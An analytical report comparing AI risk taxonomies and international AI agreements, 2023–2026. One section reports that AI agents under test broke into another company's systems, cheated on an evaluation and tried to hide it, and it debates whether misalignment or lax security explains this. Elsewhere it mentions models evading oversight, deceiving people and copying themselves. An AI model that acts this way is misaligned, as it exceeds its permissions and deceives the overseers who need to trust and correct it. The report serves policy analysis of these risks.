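- unsafe autonomous operation of systems
- advice in regulated fields such as medicine
- unfair market practices
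- misrepresentation
- violations of specific rights
- privacy violations
- types of sensitive data
- discriminatory activities
- other crimes

The ten categories do not include cyberattacks or weapons. They do include privacy and discrimination, which most of the later lists written for security purposes leave out.

Only the American order covered harm to workers, such as intrusive surveillance or worse jobs, and no company policy mentioned it. Disruption of social order appeared only in Chinese rules and in the policies of two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Baidu. Their policies covered more than 90% of the categories in China's main rules on generative AI, probably because the companies have to comply with those rules.

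The lists also agree less as categories get narrower. Every company policy prohibited harassment, but no company named more than six of the 11 forms the team found, such as threats and doxxing (publishing someone's private details). The EU's 23 categories include risks that appear only in recitals, the non-binding passages that explain a law's aims, and only seven of the 23 came with mandatory requirements.

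AIR 2024 is weak evidence about the most severe security risks because it excluded the frameworks that companies use to decide whether a model's biological or cyber capabilities make it too dangerous to release. Rules for customers also have little reason to mention AI systems that escape their makers' control. The study is also out of date. It was written before the AI Act took effect and before the EU's code for the most capable models was drafted. President Trump has since revoked Biden's order, and China has issued a national standard for chatbots.

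#### American states and the federal government

Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, made a similar comparison within the United States. They found that 31 states had set up committees on AI and that 18 of these had published reports. They matched every explicit mention of a risk in the 18 reports to the 24 subdomains of the AI Risk Repository, the database of published risk lists. They then compared the results with the share of documents in the Repository's March 2025 edition that mention each risk.

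| Risk | Repository documents | State reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals | 48% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Attacks on AI systems | 37% | 16% |
| People's loss of control over their own decisions | 33% | 5% |
| Power centralisation | 41% | 16% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 51% | 50% |
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 41% | 44% |
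| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |

The paper's text gives 13% instead of 16% for cyberattacks and weapons, but no number of reports out of 18 produces 13%. Three reports would be 16.7%, so 16% is probably that figure rounded down.

Part of the difference on unequal performance comes from the coding. Migineishvili and colleagues could match one risk to several subdomains, and counted a warning about biased training data under both discrimination and unequal performance. The Repository's coders chose one subdomain per entry. Migineishvili's team also used a lenient statistical threshold for 24 comparisons, so a few differences could stand out by chance. The team acknowledges that the Repository contains only documents that classify AI risks, whereas the committees could discuss whatever they liked.

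None of the 18 reports mentions AI pursuing its own goals. This can't plausibly be a coincidence, but the committees' purpose can explain it. Most wanted to govern AI responsibly, help their state's economy or improve its public services. State governments regulate employers and buy software, but they aren't responsible for national defense.

Federal texts emphasize different risks. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) sorted 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026 by the same 24 subdomains. They used a language model that they chose after comparing several models with human reviewers on six documents. System security, robustness and governance failures received the most attention, while environmental harm, devalued human effort and multi-agent risks received little. Many of the documents are proposals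 that never became law, and most that mention a risk devote no more than a few sentences to it, so the study measures attention to risks rather than protection against them.

### A crosswalk of eight lists

The table below compares the broader lists. "Yes" means the risk is an entry or a main topic in the list. "Part" means the list covers the risk only in passing, in a milder form or for a narrower purpose. "No" means the list has no entry for the risk, though the same organisation may cover it elsewhere.

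| Risk | MIT's 24 categories | International AI Safety Report, 2026 | UN panel | EU code | UK AI Security Institute | Alan Turing Institute | US agencies, 2025–26 | China's Framework 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks that use AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes |
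| Attacks on AI systems | Yes | Part | Yes | Part | Part | No | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation and disinformation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Part | Yes |
| Concentration of power | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Discrimination | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | Part | Yes |
| Jobs and the economy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Environmental damage | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |

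The Delphi survey of 272 experts used MIT's categories, so it shares the first column. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues gave American security practitioners a separate list for each part of their survey, but their questions touched on all of the first five rows. The technical catalogues include little outside the row on attacks against AI systems.

#### The three risks on nearly every list

Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control appear on all eight lists, at least in part. California's Senate Bill 53, a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and the EU code also address loss of control (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on using computer chips to verify international agreements, argues that states agree more on avoiding loss of control than on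 whether bias and misinformation are safety problems. It adds that the likelihood of loss of control is still very uncertain.

The entries for these three risks differ. MIT combines cyberattacks and weapons in one category, while the other lists mostly separate them. The UN panel discusses biological weapons mainly as a gap in the evidence. The American agencies define a "control incident", which may last only a minute, but have no entry for a permanent loss of control.

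#### Manipulation and concentrated power

Most lists include manipulation, but they disagree about what makes it harmful. The EU code focuses on the distortion of what people believe or do, the Turing Institute on democratic instability, and China's framework on fake or harmful content and its effects on how people think. If a chatbot persuaded thousands of people to join a lawful protest against their government, a Chinese regulator could object to the protest itself, while a European regulator would need to ask whether the chatbot had manipulated anyone. In the United States, by contrast, the Trump administration told the standards agency NIST to remove references to misinformation from NIST's main risk framework.

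Only MIT and the UN panel clearly include concentration of power. The Delphi experts placed it in their top five for severity, so its absence elsewhere doesn't mean that specialists consider it minor. An entry might have to name governments among those who could abuse AI, which a government is unlikely to do in its own list. In a foreword to the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, says that the report reviews the concentration of power, but the contents page has no entry for it.

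#### What drops out under "security"

Only the lists from MIT, the UN panel and China include all three of discrimination, jobs and the environment. These lists cover AI risks in general. The EU code, the British institutes and the American agencies have narrower remits, and their lists omit most or all of these subjects. The American "Part" for discrimination refers to a NIST working group that treats bias mainly as a flaw in tools for intelligence analysts.

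These omissions mostly reflect how the lists define "security". AIR 2024 found rules or policies against discrimination in the EU, the United States and China, so all three governments had recognised the problem. According to the paper on computer chips, bias and misinformation are "not clearly matters of international security". A government can recognise discrimination as a problem without treating it as a security matter, and leave it to its equality regulator while its security institute tests models for dangerous knowledge.

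### How much two lists overlap

A simple overlap measure, the Jaccard index, gives a more precise comparison of two lists. It divides the number of entries they share by the number of distinct entries on both:

overlap = shared entries / (entries on list A + entries on list B − shared entries)

The subtraction stops shared entries from counting twice. Repeats within a list also need removing. For example, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) names cyber offence twice when it lists the EU code's four risks, so counting every mention would give five.

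The code's four categories are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The Turing Institute's five are cyberattacks, democratic instability, AI misalignment, loss of meaningful human control, and chemical and biological misuse. Under strict matching, cyber offence pairs with cyberattacks, CBRN with chemical and biological misuse, and loss of control with loss of meaningful human control. The lists therefore share three of six distinct categories, an overlap of 50%.

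If "harmful manipulation" also matches "democratic instability", the lists share four of five distinct entries, and the overlap rises to 80%. One person's judgement about two phrases has a large effect here because the lists are so short. For two lists of 24 entries, going from 12 matches to 13 would raise the overlap only from 33% to 37%.

There are good arguments on both sides of that judgement. Propaganda made with AI is an obvious way to destabilise a democracy, and a company that tests its model for manipulation would help with both problems. But instability can have other causes, such as mass unemployment, and manipulation can do serious harm without destabilising a democracy. For example, a model could trick one minister into a disastrous decision, which the EU code covers because it includes manipulation of powerful decision-makers.

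Even the strict count includes two questionable matches, weapons and loss of control. The EU's weapons category includes nuclear and radiological weapons, while the Turing Institute's does not. An army whose officers approve an AI system's plans without reading them has lost meaningful control by the Turing Institute's standard, though probably not by the EU's. Rejecting both matches leaves only cyberattacks, one shared entry out of eight (12.5%), while accepting the match for manipulation and combining misalignment with loss of control, as the EU code does, raises the overlap to 100%.

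An overlap percentage therefore cannot be interpreted without the rule for matching. The same percentage can also describe different relationships between lists. All four EU risks have a counterpart among the eight entries of the International AI Safety Report, which gives an overlap of 50%. The strict figure for the EU and the Turing Institute is also 50%, but each of those lists has entries that the other lacks.

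### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

Matching by headings goes most badly wrong with "systemic risk", which the International AI Safety Report and EU law use for entirely different risks.

| Text | What makes a risk systemic | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | It comes from wide use of AI across society | Labour market; human autonomy |
| EU AI Act and its code | It comes from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and can do large-scale harm | CBRN; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation |

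The two sets of "systemic risks" have no entries in common. The International AI Safety Report covers all four of the EU's risks, but it puts cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and manipulation under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. A company asked to assess "systemic risks" might test whether its model can write malware if it used the EU's list, or study how the model affects call-centre workers if it used the report's.

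*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses "global and systemic risks" in another sense, to mean threats to strategic security, international peace and human survival. It discusses autonomous weapons and human control over nuclear weapons in connection with these risks. The EU AI Act excludes AI used only for military purposes, so the EU's definition does not cover some of the gravest systemic risks in this paper.

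### One breach under several lists

Applying the lists to a real event tests how well they fit facts their writers may not have expected, while comparing headings shows only how the lists are worded.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in was part of a series of incidents between May and July in which agents got around restrictions, cheated on an evaluation and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a page about the first thematic brief from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

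| List | Where the breach fits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Loss of control, a malfunction | Its cyberattacks entry comes under malicious use, and no person intended this attack |
| MIT's categories | AI pursuing its own goals, possibly also multi-agent risks | The agents pursued a goal nobody had assigned, and communicated with one another |
| EU code | Loss of control and cyber offence | It concerns both how a model behaves and what it can attack |
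| US agencies | A control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face | The category depends on whether the AI was the source or the target |
| Turing Institute | Misalignment and cyberattack | The agents acted against their makers' intentions |
| China's Framework 2.0 | AI that escapes human control, or a cyberattack | The framework puts these in different main categories |

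The breach is hardest to place in schemes that sort by intent. It was a cyberattack in the ordinary sense, but the International AI Safety Report classes cyberattacks as something malicious people do. MIT's causal scheme can record an AI system as the cause, but it also sorts risks by whether they arise before or after deployment, which is awkward here. The agents were still being tested, so the cause arose before deployment, but the victim was an outside company that had no part in the test.

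Whether the breach counts as loss of control also depends on the definition. The International AI Safety Report's definition requires that there be no clear path to regaining control, and OpenAI did stop the agents, so strictly the breach falls short. The UN panel's brief uses a broader definition, in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel, so even projects led by the same scientist can classify an event differently.

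#### A security lapse or a training problem

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, gives two explanations of the breach. The "default interpretation and immediate lesson" is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The panel considers it more serious that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done.

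The two explanations call for different remedies. If the problem is lax security, OpenAI needs better barriers and closer monitoring. Those measures will also help for a while if the problem is training, but a more capable agent may learn to plan around them. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief's explanation of the difference. An AI system that makes mistakes through ignorance usually improves as it becomes more competent, but one whose goal conflicts with its user's intentions may get worse because it becomes better at pursuing that goal.

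Both explanations can be true, in which case both problems need fixing. The UN brief reports that several layers of safeguards failed at once, which it presents as an illustration of why people need to combine them. Bengio adds that the breach is not the only time misaligned goals have been observed, which supports the training explanation. The panel points out that stopping this incident doesn't show that people could stop more capable agents, and the panel doesn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is.

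Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject the emphasis on misalignment. They argue that the system did what OpenAI built it to do, and that harmful shortcuts follow logically when developers give agents a fixed goal, remove the legitimate ways to reach it and enforce few rules. They say words such as "cheat" and "sacrifice" suggest motives that language models don't have and make a company's failure look like a technical mystery. They would rely on corporate liability, which they say already gives sufficient grounds for action and doesn't depend on contested predictions of catastrophe.

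Their criticism identifies a weakness in the lists. None of the government lists has an entry for a developer's negligence, and the nearest MIT categories, competitive dynamics and governance failure, cover pressures and institutions rather than one company's conduct. Lists of risks from AI systems naturally focus on the systems rather than on their developers.

The critics' case against the brief is weaker. The panel did call overlooked security practice the default interpretation, and the brief says its shorthand about goals and cheating refers to observable behaviour that follows from "deliberate corporate choices". It also discusses civil liability, but warns that courts may struggle to establish causation and that losses may be too large for one firm to cover. OpenAI's responsibility also doesn't make the agents' behaviour unimportant. A court that held the company liable would still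 want to know whether better barriers would prevent it from happening again.

#### Other labels for the breach

The OECD runs a monitor that logs AI incidents from news reports and uses AI to explain its labels. Its first entry on the breach, *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), attributes it to "malfunction and unauthorized use" and lists harm to property and reputation. An entry six days later, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), describes a malfunction or a failure of containment. A September entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), covers both the breach and the agents' takeover of a German programming site, and gives the cause as "malfunction and misuse".

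The labels are not official OECD views, and the entries cover slightly different sets of events. Someone counting incidents in the monitor could still count the breach three times, once as misuse. The "misuse" label makes more sense if it refers to careless use by OpenAI, which is close to what Tucker and colleagues argue. It is an odd label if it means harm that a person causes deliberately, since no person directed the attack.

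IST, the think tank that surveyed American security practitioners, treats the breach as evidence of loss of control in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. It lists the breach first among its "indications", or documented cases of worrying patterns, and grades warnings from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental compromise of control). Unlike a single category, a graded scale can distinguish a brief escape from a permanent one.

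### How independent the lists are

The eight lists' agreement on three core risks is weaker evidence than it would be if separate groups had written them, because some of the same people worked on several lists. Stephen Casper of MIT, Malcolm Murray of the non-profit SaferAI and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI helped write the 2026 International AI Safety Report and are also co-authors of the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. So are Ben Bucknall, Jessica Newman and Patricia Paskov. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who led the survey of American practitioners, also co-authored the Delphi study. Hernan Huwyler, whose taxonomy links technical threats to legal costs, took part in the study as an expert, according to its acknowledgements.

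Many of the Delphi study's co-authors are experts who answered its questions, so their names on the paper don't mean that they designed the study. Six people out of 272 would have little effect on the panel's answers about its main concerns, but they could matter more for a risk that only 34 people rated, if all six were among them. The same six make up almost a fifth of the 33 named writers of the International AI Safety Report, so they could have influenced its text, although Bengio had the final say.

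The Delphi survey, the study of state reports and the study of federal documents all sorted their material into MIT's 24 subdomains, so none of them can independently support that scheme. Peter Slattery, Alexander Saeri and Neil Thompson worked on both the Delphi survey and the federal study, but this overlap probably matters less than the shared categories. The Repository's 74 documents include two editions of the International AI Safety Report.

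The British lists are also closely connected to the International AI Safety Report. techUK's summary of the AI Security Institute's research agenda cites the 2025 edition to support the view that danger may come from models acting on their own. The institute supplies part of the report's secretariat. The Alan Turing Institute reviewed the 2026 draft, and one of the writers, Vasilios Mavroudis, works there. This overlap isn't improper in a field with few specialists, but it means that the inclusion of loss of control by the Turing Institute, the AI Security Institute and the International AI Safety Report is not three separate confirmations.

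The state committees probably had fewer ties to these researchers. New Jersey's committee, for example, consulted 35 outside participants, 19 of them from industry and 11 from universities. None of the 18 state reports mentions AI that pursues its own goals. The committees may have left it out because their remit was local, or because the idea of loss of control spread from list to list within a small circle of researchers.

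China's framework is evidence against that explanation. A Chinese standards committee wrote it for Chinese industry and organised it differently from the Western lists, but still included loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons. The list isn't fully independent either, because the committee may have known the Western literature and the framework was partly an effort to build global consensus. But it also contains several risks that Western lists omit, such as foreign restrictions on the supply of chips, which suggests that the committee did more than copy.

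## What international agreements have chosen to cover

Almost every expert and government list includes cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. But between November 2023 and November 2026, governments endorsed some international texts that name all three and others that name none. The texts are all voluntary, so their categories matter mainly for their influence on what governments and companies test, report or fund.

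### Bletchley: wide agreement on risks, narrow agreement on testing

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), endorsed by 28 countries and the European Union (EU) at the first such summit, covers two groups of risk. The first comes from AI in daily life and includes bias, loss of privacy and deceptive content. The second comes from the most capable models, which could do harm through deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control". The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI that amplifies disinformation.

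China, the United States, India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia all took part, and New Zealand joined a year later. Agreement among such a wide group required flexibility about categories, so the declaration leaves each country free to make "classifications and categorisations of risk based on national circumstances". A government could therefore endorse it and still treat engineered pathogens as a matter for its health ministry.

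The signatories promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, write their own policies and meet again. They also agreed to support the research effort that became the International AI Safety Report, but they did not promise to do any testing together.

Only some of the governments that agreed on the risks in November 2023 also backed joint testing on the second day. UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU as supporters of governments and developers working together on testing, along with companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All ten countries were rich democracies, and China was not among them.

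### Seoul: a promise of shared limits

Agreements from the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, covered more specific risks and included a more ambitious promise. On the first day, leaders of the ten countries and the EU that had backed testing at Bletchley signed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK Government, 2024), which treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals and supports cooperation between national AI safety institutes.

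The next day, a larger group of ministers signed a second text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Twenty-seven countries and the EU endorsed it. Brazil, China and Ireland, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, are not among them, while Mexico and New Zealand are new.

The ministers said a model could create severe risks if it could give non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or if it was able or inclined to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting round safeguards, or copying itself without permission. This was more specific than the Bletchley Declaration, which had referred to "biotechnology" and "issues of control", because it named a particular kind of weapon and behaviour that a laboratory could test for.

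The more precise list is also narrower. It covers a terrorist seeking a pathogen but not a state's weapons programme, and it doesn't name cyberattacks or disinformation. The ministers mentioned adversarial attacks on AI only as something a model's safeguards should withstand.

The countries also planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe without extra protection. They wanted proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris. In its account of the earlier summit, the UK Government called this the first time countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds.

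Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, similarly promised to publish frameworks that define intolerable risks. According to the UK Government, they also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the frameworks published by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, the Korean company Naver and others. Each company wrote its own framework, so a risk that one considers intolerable could be acceptable to another.

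### Paris and New Delhi: access before danger

About 60 countries and organisations, including China, India, France and the EU, signed the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) in Paris in February 2025. The signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note" the companies' commitments, but they set no thresholds or other limits and do not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The problems they do name are the digital divide, market concentration, changes to work, AI's energy use, and threats to the integrity of information.

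A note at the top of the statement limits it to civil uses of AI. This limit doesn't explain the missing risks, because the note says that earlier summits had the same limit, and Bletchley's signatories still discussed cybersecurity and biotechnology.

The programme changed as well. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes discussions of risk as "not so much deprioritised as excised". Groups that wanted to present work on security threats or the companies' new safety frameworks hurriedly booked hotels around the city, and the organisers gave the new International AI Safety Report a back room.

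Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris summit statement for different reasons. The British government complained that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address national security, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI palpable* (2025) also reports that Britain thought the statement did not go far enough on security. Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI institute to emphasise security. US Vice President JD Vance, by contrast, warned delegates that too much regulation could hold the industry back. The two refusals are therefore not evidence that the governments shared a view of the risks.

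The Paris summit did lead to some practical work on its chosen subjects. Nine countries, including India, Kenya, Nigeria and Morocco, founded a platform to support AI in the public interest, with technical help on data, computing power, talent and finance. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, to be run with the International Energy Agency, and planned a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

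The summit in New Delhi in February 2026 went further in the same direction. NewsX (2026) reproduces the declaration, which has seven themes: access to AI resources, economic growth, secure and trusted AI, science, social empowerment, skills and energy efficiency. The security section recognises "the importance of security in AI systems" and supports voluntary measures led by industry, but does not specify what AI systems need securing against. The declaration's most definite warning is about AI's growing demands on energy, infrastructure and natural resources.

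Initially, 88 countries and international organisations endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) later counted 91. The endorsers included Britain, Russia, China and the United States. The declaration was the first AI summit text since Bletchley to have both American and Chinese support, and it required very little of either country.

The participants only "take note" of voluntary platforms and guidelines, or recognise their development, without promising to join any particular project. These include the Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools and benchmarks, and a charter on spreading access to AI. Fortune (2026) described the week as big on investment and thinner on binding commitments. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced more than $250 billion of investment in infrastructure in India, but this was not a commitment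 to help other signatories.

### Geneva: every country at the table

All the summits were by invitation, but the United Nations opened its Global Dialogue on AI Governance to all 193 member states. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the UN panel presented its preliminary report there. According to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), the UN counted 118 countries that had taken part in none of the influential processes on AI governance.

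IISD (2026), which reports on sustainable development negotiations, summarises the four priorities that UN Secretary-General António Guterres set out: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. These are aims rather than risks. A red line could be a ban on AI control of nuclear weapons or a limit on mass surveillance, so governments that support red lines in principle may still want different ones.

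The organisers' concerns were more specific. In Kawamori's *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'*, an interview published by UN News, the Estonian ambassador Rein Tammsaar, who co-chaired the Dialogue, named coercion, propaganda and damage to democratic institutions. His co-chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, stressed that some countries still lack reliable internet connections. Yoshua Bengio, speaking for the scientific panel, warned that there is no scientific guarantee that more capable AI won't do catastrophic harm, with or without a malicious user.

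The Geneva meeting's main practical result was a place to continue the discussion, and the next session is due in New York in May 2027. A few days before the meeting, Guterres promised proposals to help countries build the capacity to deal with AI, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).

### Two texts with companies

When break-ins by AI agents became public over the summer, they brought attention back to security risks. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. No other government took part, so the accord is international only in its effects, because people worldwide use the companies' models.

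The accord lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also asks companies to ensure their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. This provision is related to loss of control but much narrower, because a model could deceive its operators without breaking into any system.

Business Standard describes the accord's four layers of protection. Companies monitor their models' abilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor tests the safeguards, and a board committee oversees everything. The accord doesn't specify a common auditor or testing method. It also leaves out the promise companies made in Seoul to withhold a model whose risks they can't reduce.

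The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended without signing. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Nobody can enforce it in court, but its measures could later become law. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that the companies had agreed to set up the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

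The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, when President Emmanuel Macron of France convened about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, mostly by video. In the opening of Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories present it as a continuation of earlier work, including the companies' Seoul commitments and a UN Security Council meeting in September. They do not mention the previous summits in Paris and New Delhi.

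The risks they selected are cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical threats, and loss of control. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) sets out what they promised to do about them:

- Governments, developers and researchers will build a common framework for evaluating models, and publish results that aren't sensitive in a shared public repository.
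- They will strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents, including cyber incidents and possible losses of control.
- Developers will disclose their models' known risks, give qualified independent experts access, and build ways to shut the models down.
- Governments will open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

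This is a more practical list than any in the summit declarations. For example, a public repository would let countries without a testing institute see what others had found. But Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticized the text for lacking enforcement power, and notes that it sets no shared risk limits. The ministers in Seoul had wanted proposals for such limits by early 2025. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

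Six countries signed: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. So did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere. The United States sent its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, to the meeting but didn't sign. China, Google and Meta didn't sign either. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* questions how much the pledge can achieve without the two countries that lead in AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies that signed both the White House accord and the Paris Call.

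Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting but are not among the first signatories either. The Call's risk categories do not easily explain Britain's absence, because they include the security risks that Britain had found missing in 2025. Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the British institute's expertise and said he would put AI at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways. Neither leader's statement was an objection to the text, which remains open for signature.

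Two weeks later, on 23 November, Guterres asked all countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* presents his appeal as one of the reactions to agents that had bypassed security controls. The appeal has no signatories yet, and the countries that answer it would still have to choose which risks the framework covers.

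### What the national institutes have tested together

The Paris Call's signatories want to use the work of a network of government AI institutes. The network grew out of the Seoul summit, where leaders also issued a statement of intent on the science of AI safety (Prime Minister of Canada, 2024). In a separate statement, ministers planned for the institutes to share evaluation datasets and work together on testing guidelines. KEI, an American think tank on Korea, noted that South Korea had promised to set up its own institute and that the institutes would meet in San Francisco later in 2024.

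The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was launched in November 2024. Its founding members were Kenya, the EU and eight rich countries, but not China. The members' first joint exercise tested an open model from Meta, Llama 3.1 405B, on academic knowledge, on whether it invented answers about documents it had been given, and on how well it worked in several languages. The second checked whether safeguards held up in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, help with fraud, and cybersecurity.

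Those exercises mostly concerned reliability, privacy and ordinary crime, and only the last exercise dealt directly with one of the three risks that recur on expert lists. None focused on biological weapons or loss of control, the two severe risks the ministers had named in Seoul. This is probably partly because ten governments can safely exchange test questions about fraud, whereas a good set of questions about making a pathogen would itself be dangerous to circulate. The exercises were also meant to find out whether institutes that ran the same test would get the same result, and a harmless subject works well for that.

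In December 2025, the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They dropped "safety" from the name, as the British and American institutes had done earlier that year. The new name describes a method, so it doesn't indicate which risks the members will examine. The Paris Call may settle that for some of them, because its proposed evaluations focus on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.

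### What China and poorer countries asked for

Many governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America complained instead that they might not get enough AI. Tammsaar told UN News that developing countries fear an AI divide so wide that they could never catch up, while the leading developers are almost all in the United States and China. On this view the danger is exclusion, which a test of one company's model can't detect.

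Every summit declaration has addressed wider access to AI. At Bletchley, governments welcomed policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity. In Seoul, ministers devoted a section to inclusivity, with plans for joint research, training and AI that works in more languages. The Paris declaration listed narrowing the digital divide as its first priority. In New Delhi, access to AI resources was the declaration's first theme.

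China has made the same case. Two weeks before Bletchley, President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI and opposed measures that disrupt the AI supply chain. In July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution on capacity-building. The Fudan University commentary on the UN panel, though not a government statement, is more detailed. It recommends public computing power and data for poorer countries, and a bigger role for them in setting standards and assessing models. It also recommends early study of export controls on chips, which China's safety framework already lists as a risk.

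Governments accepted the general request but left out export controls, the contentious part, which none of the declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi mentions. Capacity-building, which no government opposes, went into voluntary platforms, charters and guidelines. Funding it is harder. The Fudan commentary asks how Guterres's proposed Global Fund on AI can be financed, and points out that even the UN panel has only four listed donors: Germany, Japan, Spain and one foundation.

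The agreements of autumn 2026 barely cover access to AI. The White House accord does not cover it at all. The Paris Call's opening mentions AI that is "widely available to all", but its commitments concern evaluation, incidents and responsibility. Bahrain's is the only government outside Europe and North America to have signed the Call.

### Which risks stayed and which fell out

No risk appears in full in all six agreements. In the table, "Yes" means that the agreement names the risk or makes it a priority, "Part" means that it mentions the subject in passing or in a milder form, and "No" means that it does not name the risk. The table omits the Geneva Dialogue because it was a meeting and its four priorities were not categories of risk.

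| Risk | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris summit, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 | White House accord, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 | Course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Fell out in 2024, returned in September 2026 |
| Biological weapons | Part | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Fell out in 2025, returned in September 2026 |
| Chemical weapons | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Entered in 2024, fell out, returned |
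| Nuclear and radiological threats | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Entered in November 2026 |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | No | No | Part | Yes | Fell out in 2025, returned in full in November 2026 |
| Disinformation | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | Last named in 2025 |
| Bias and privacy | Yes | Part | Part | No | No | No | Faded after 2023 |
| Jobs | Part | Part | Yes | Part | No | No | Peaked in 2025 |
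| Energy and the environment | No | Part | Yes | Yes | No | No | Entered in 2024, absent since September 2026 |
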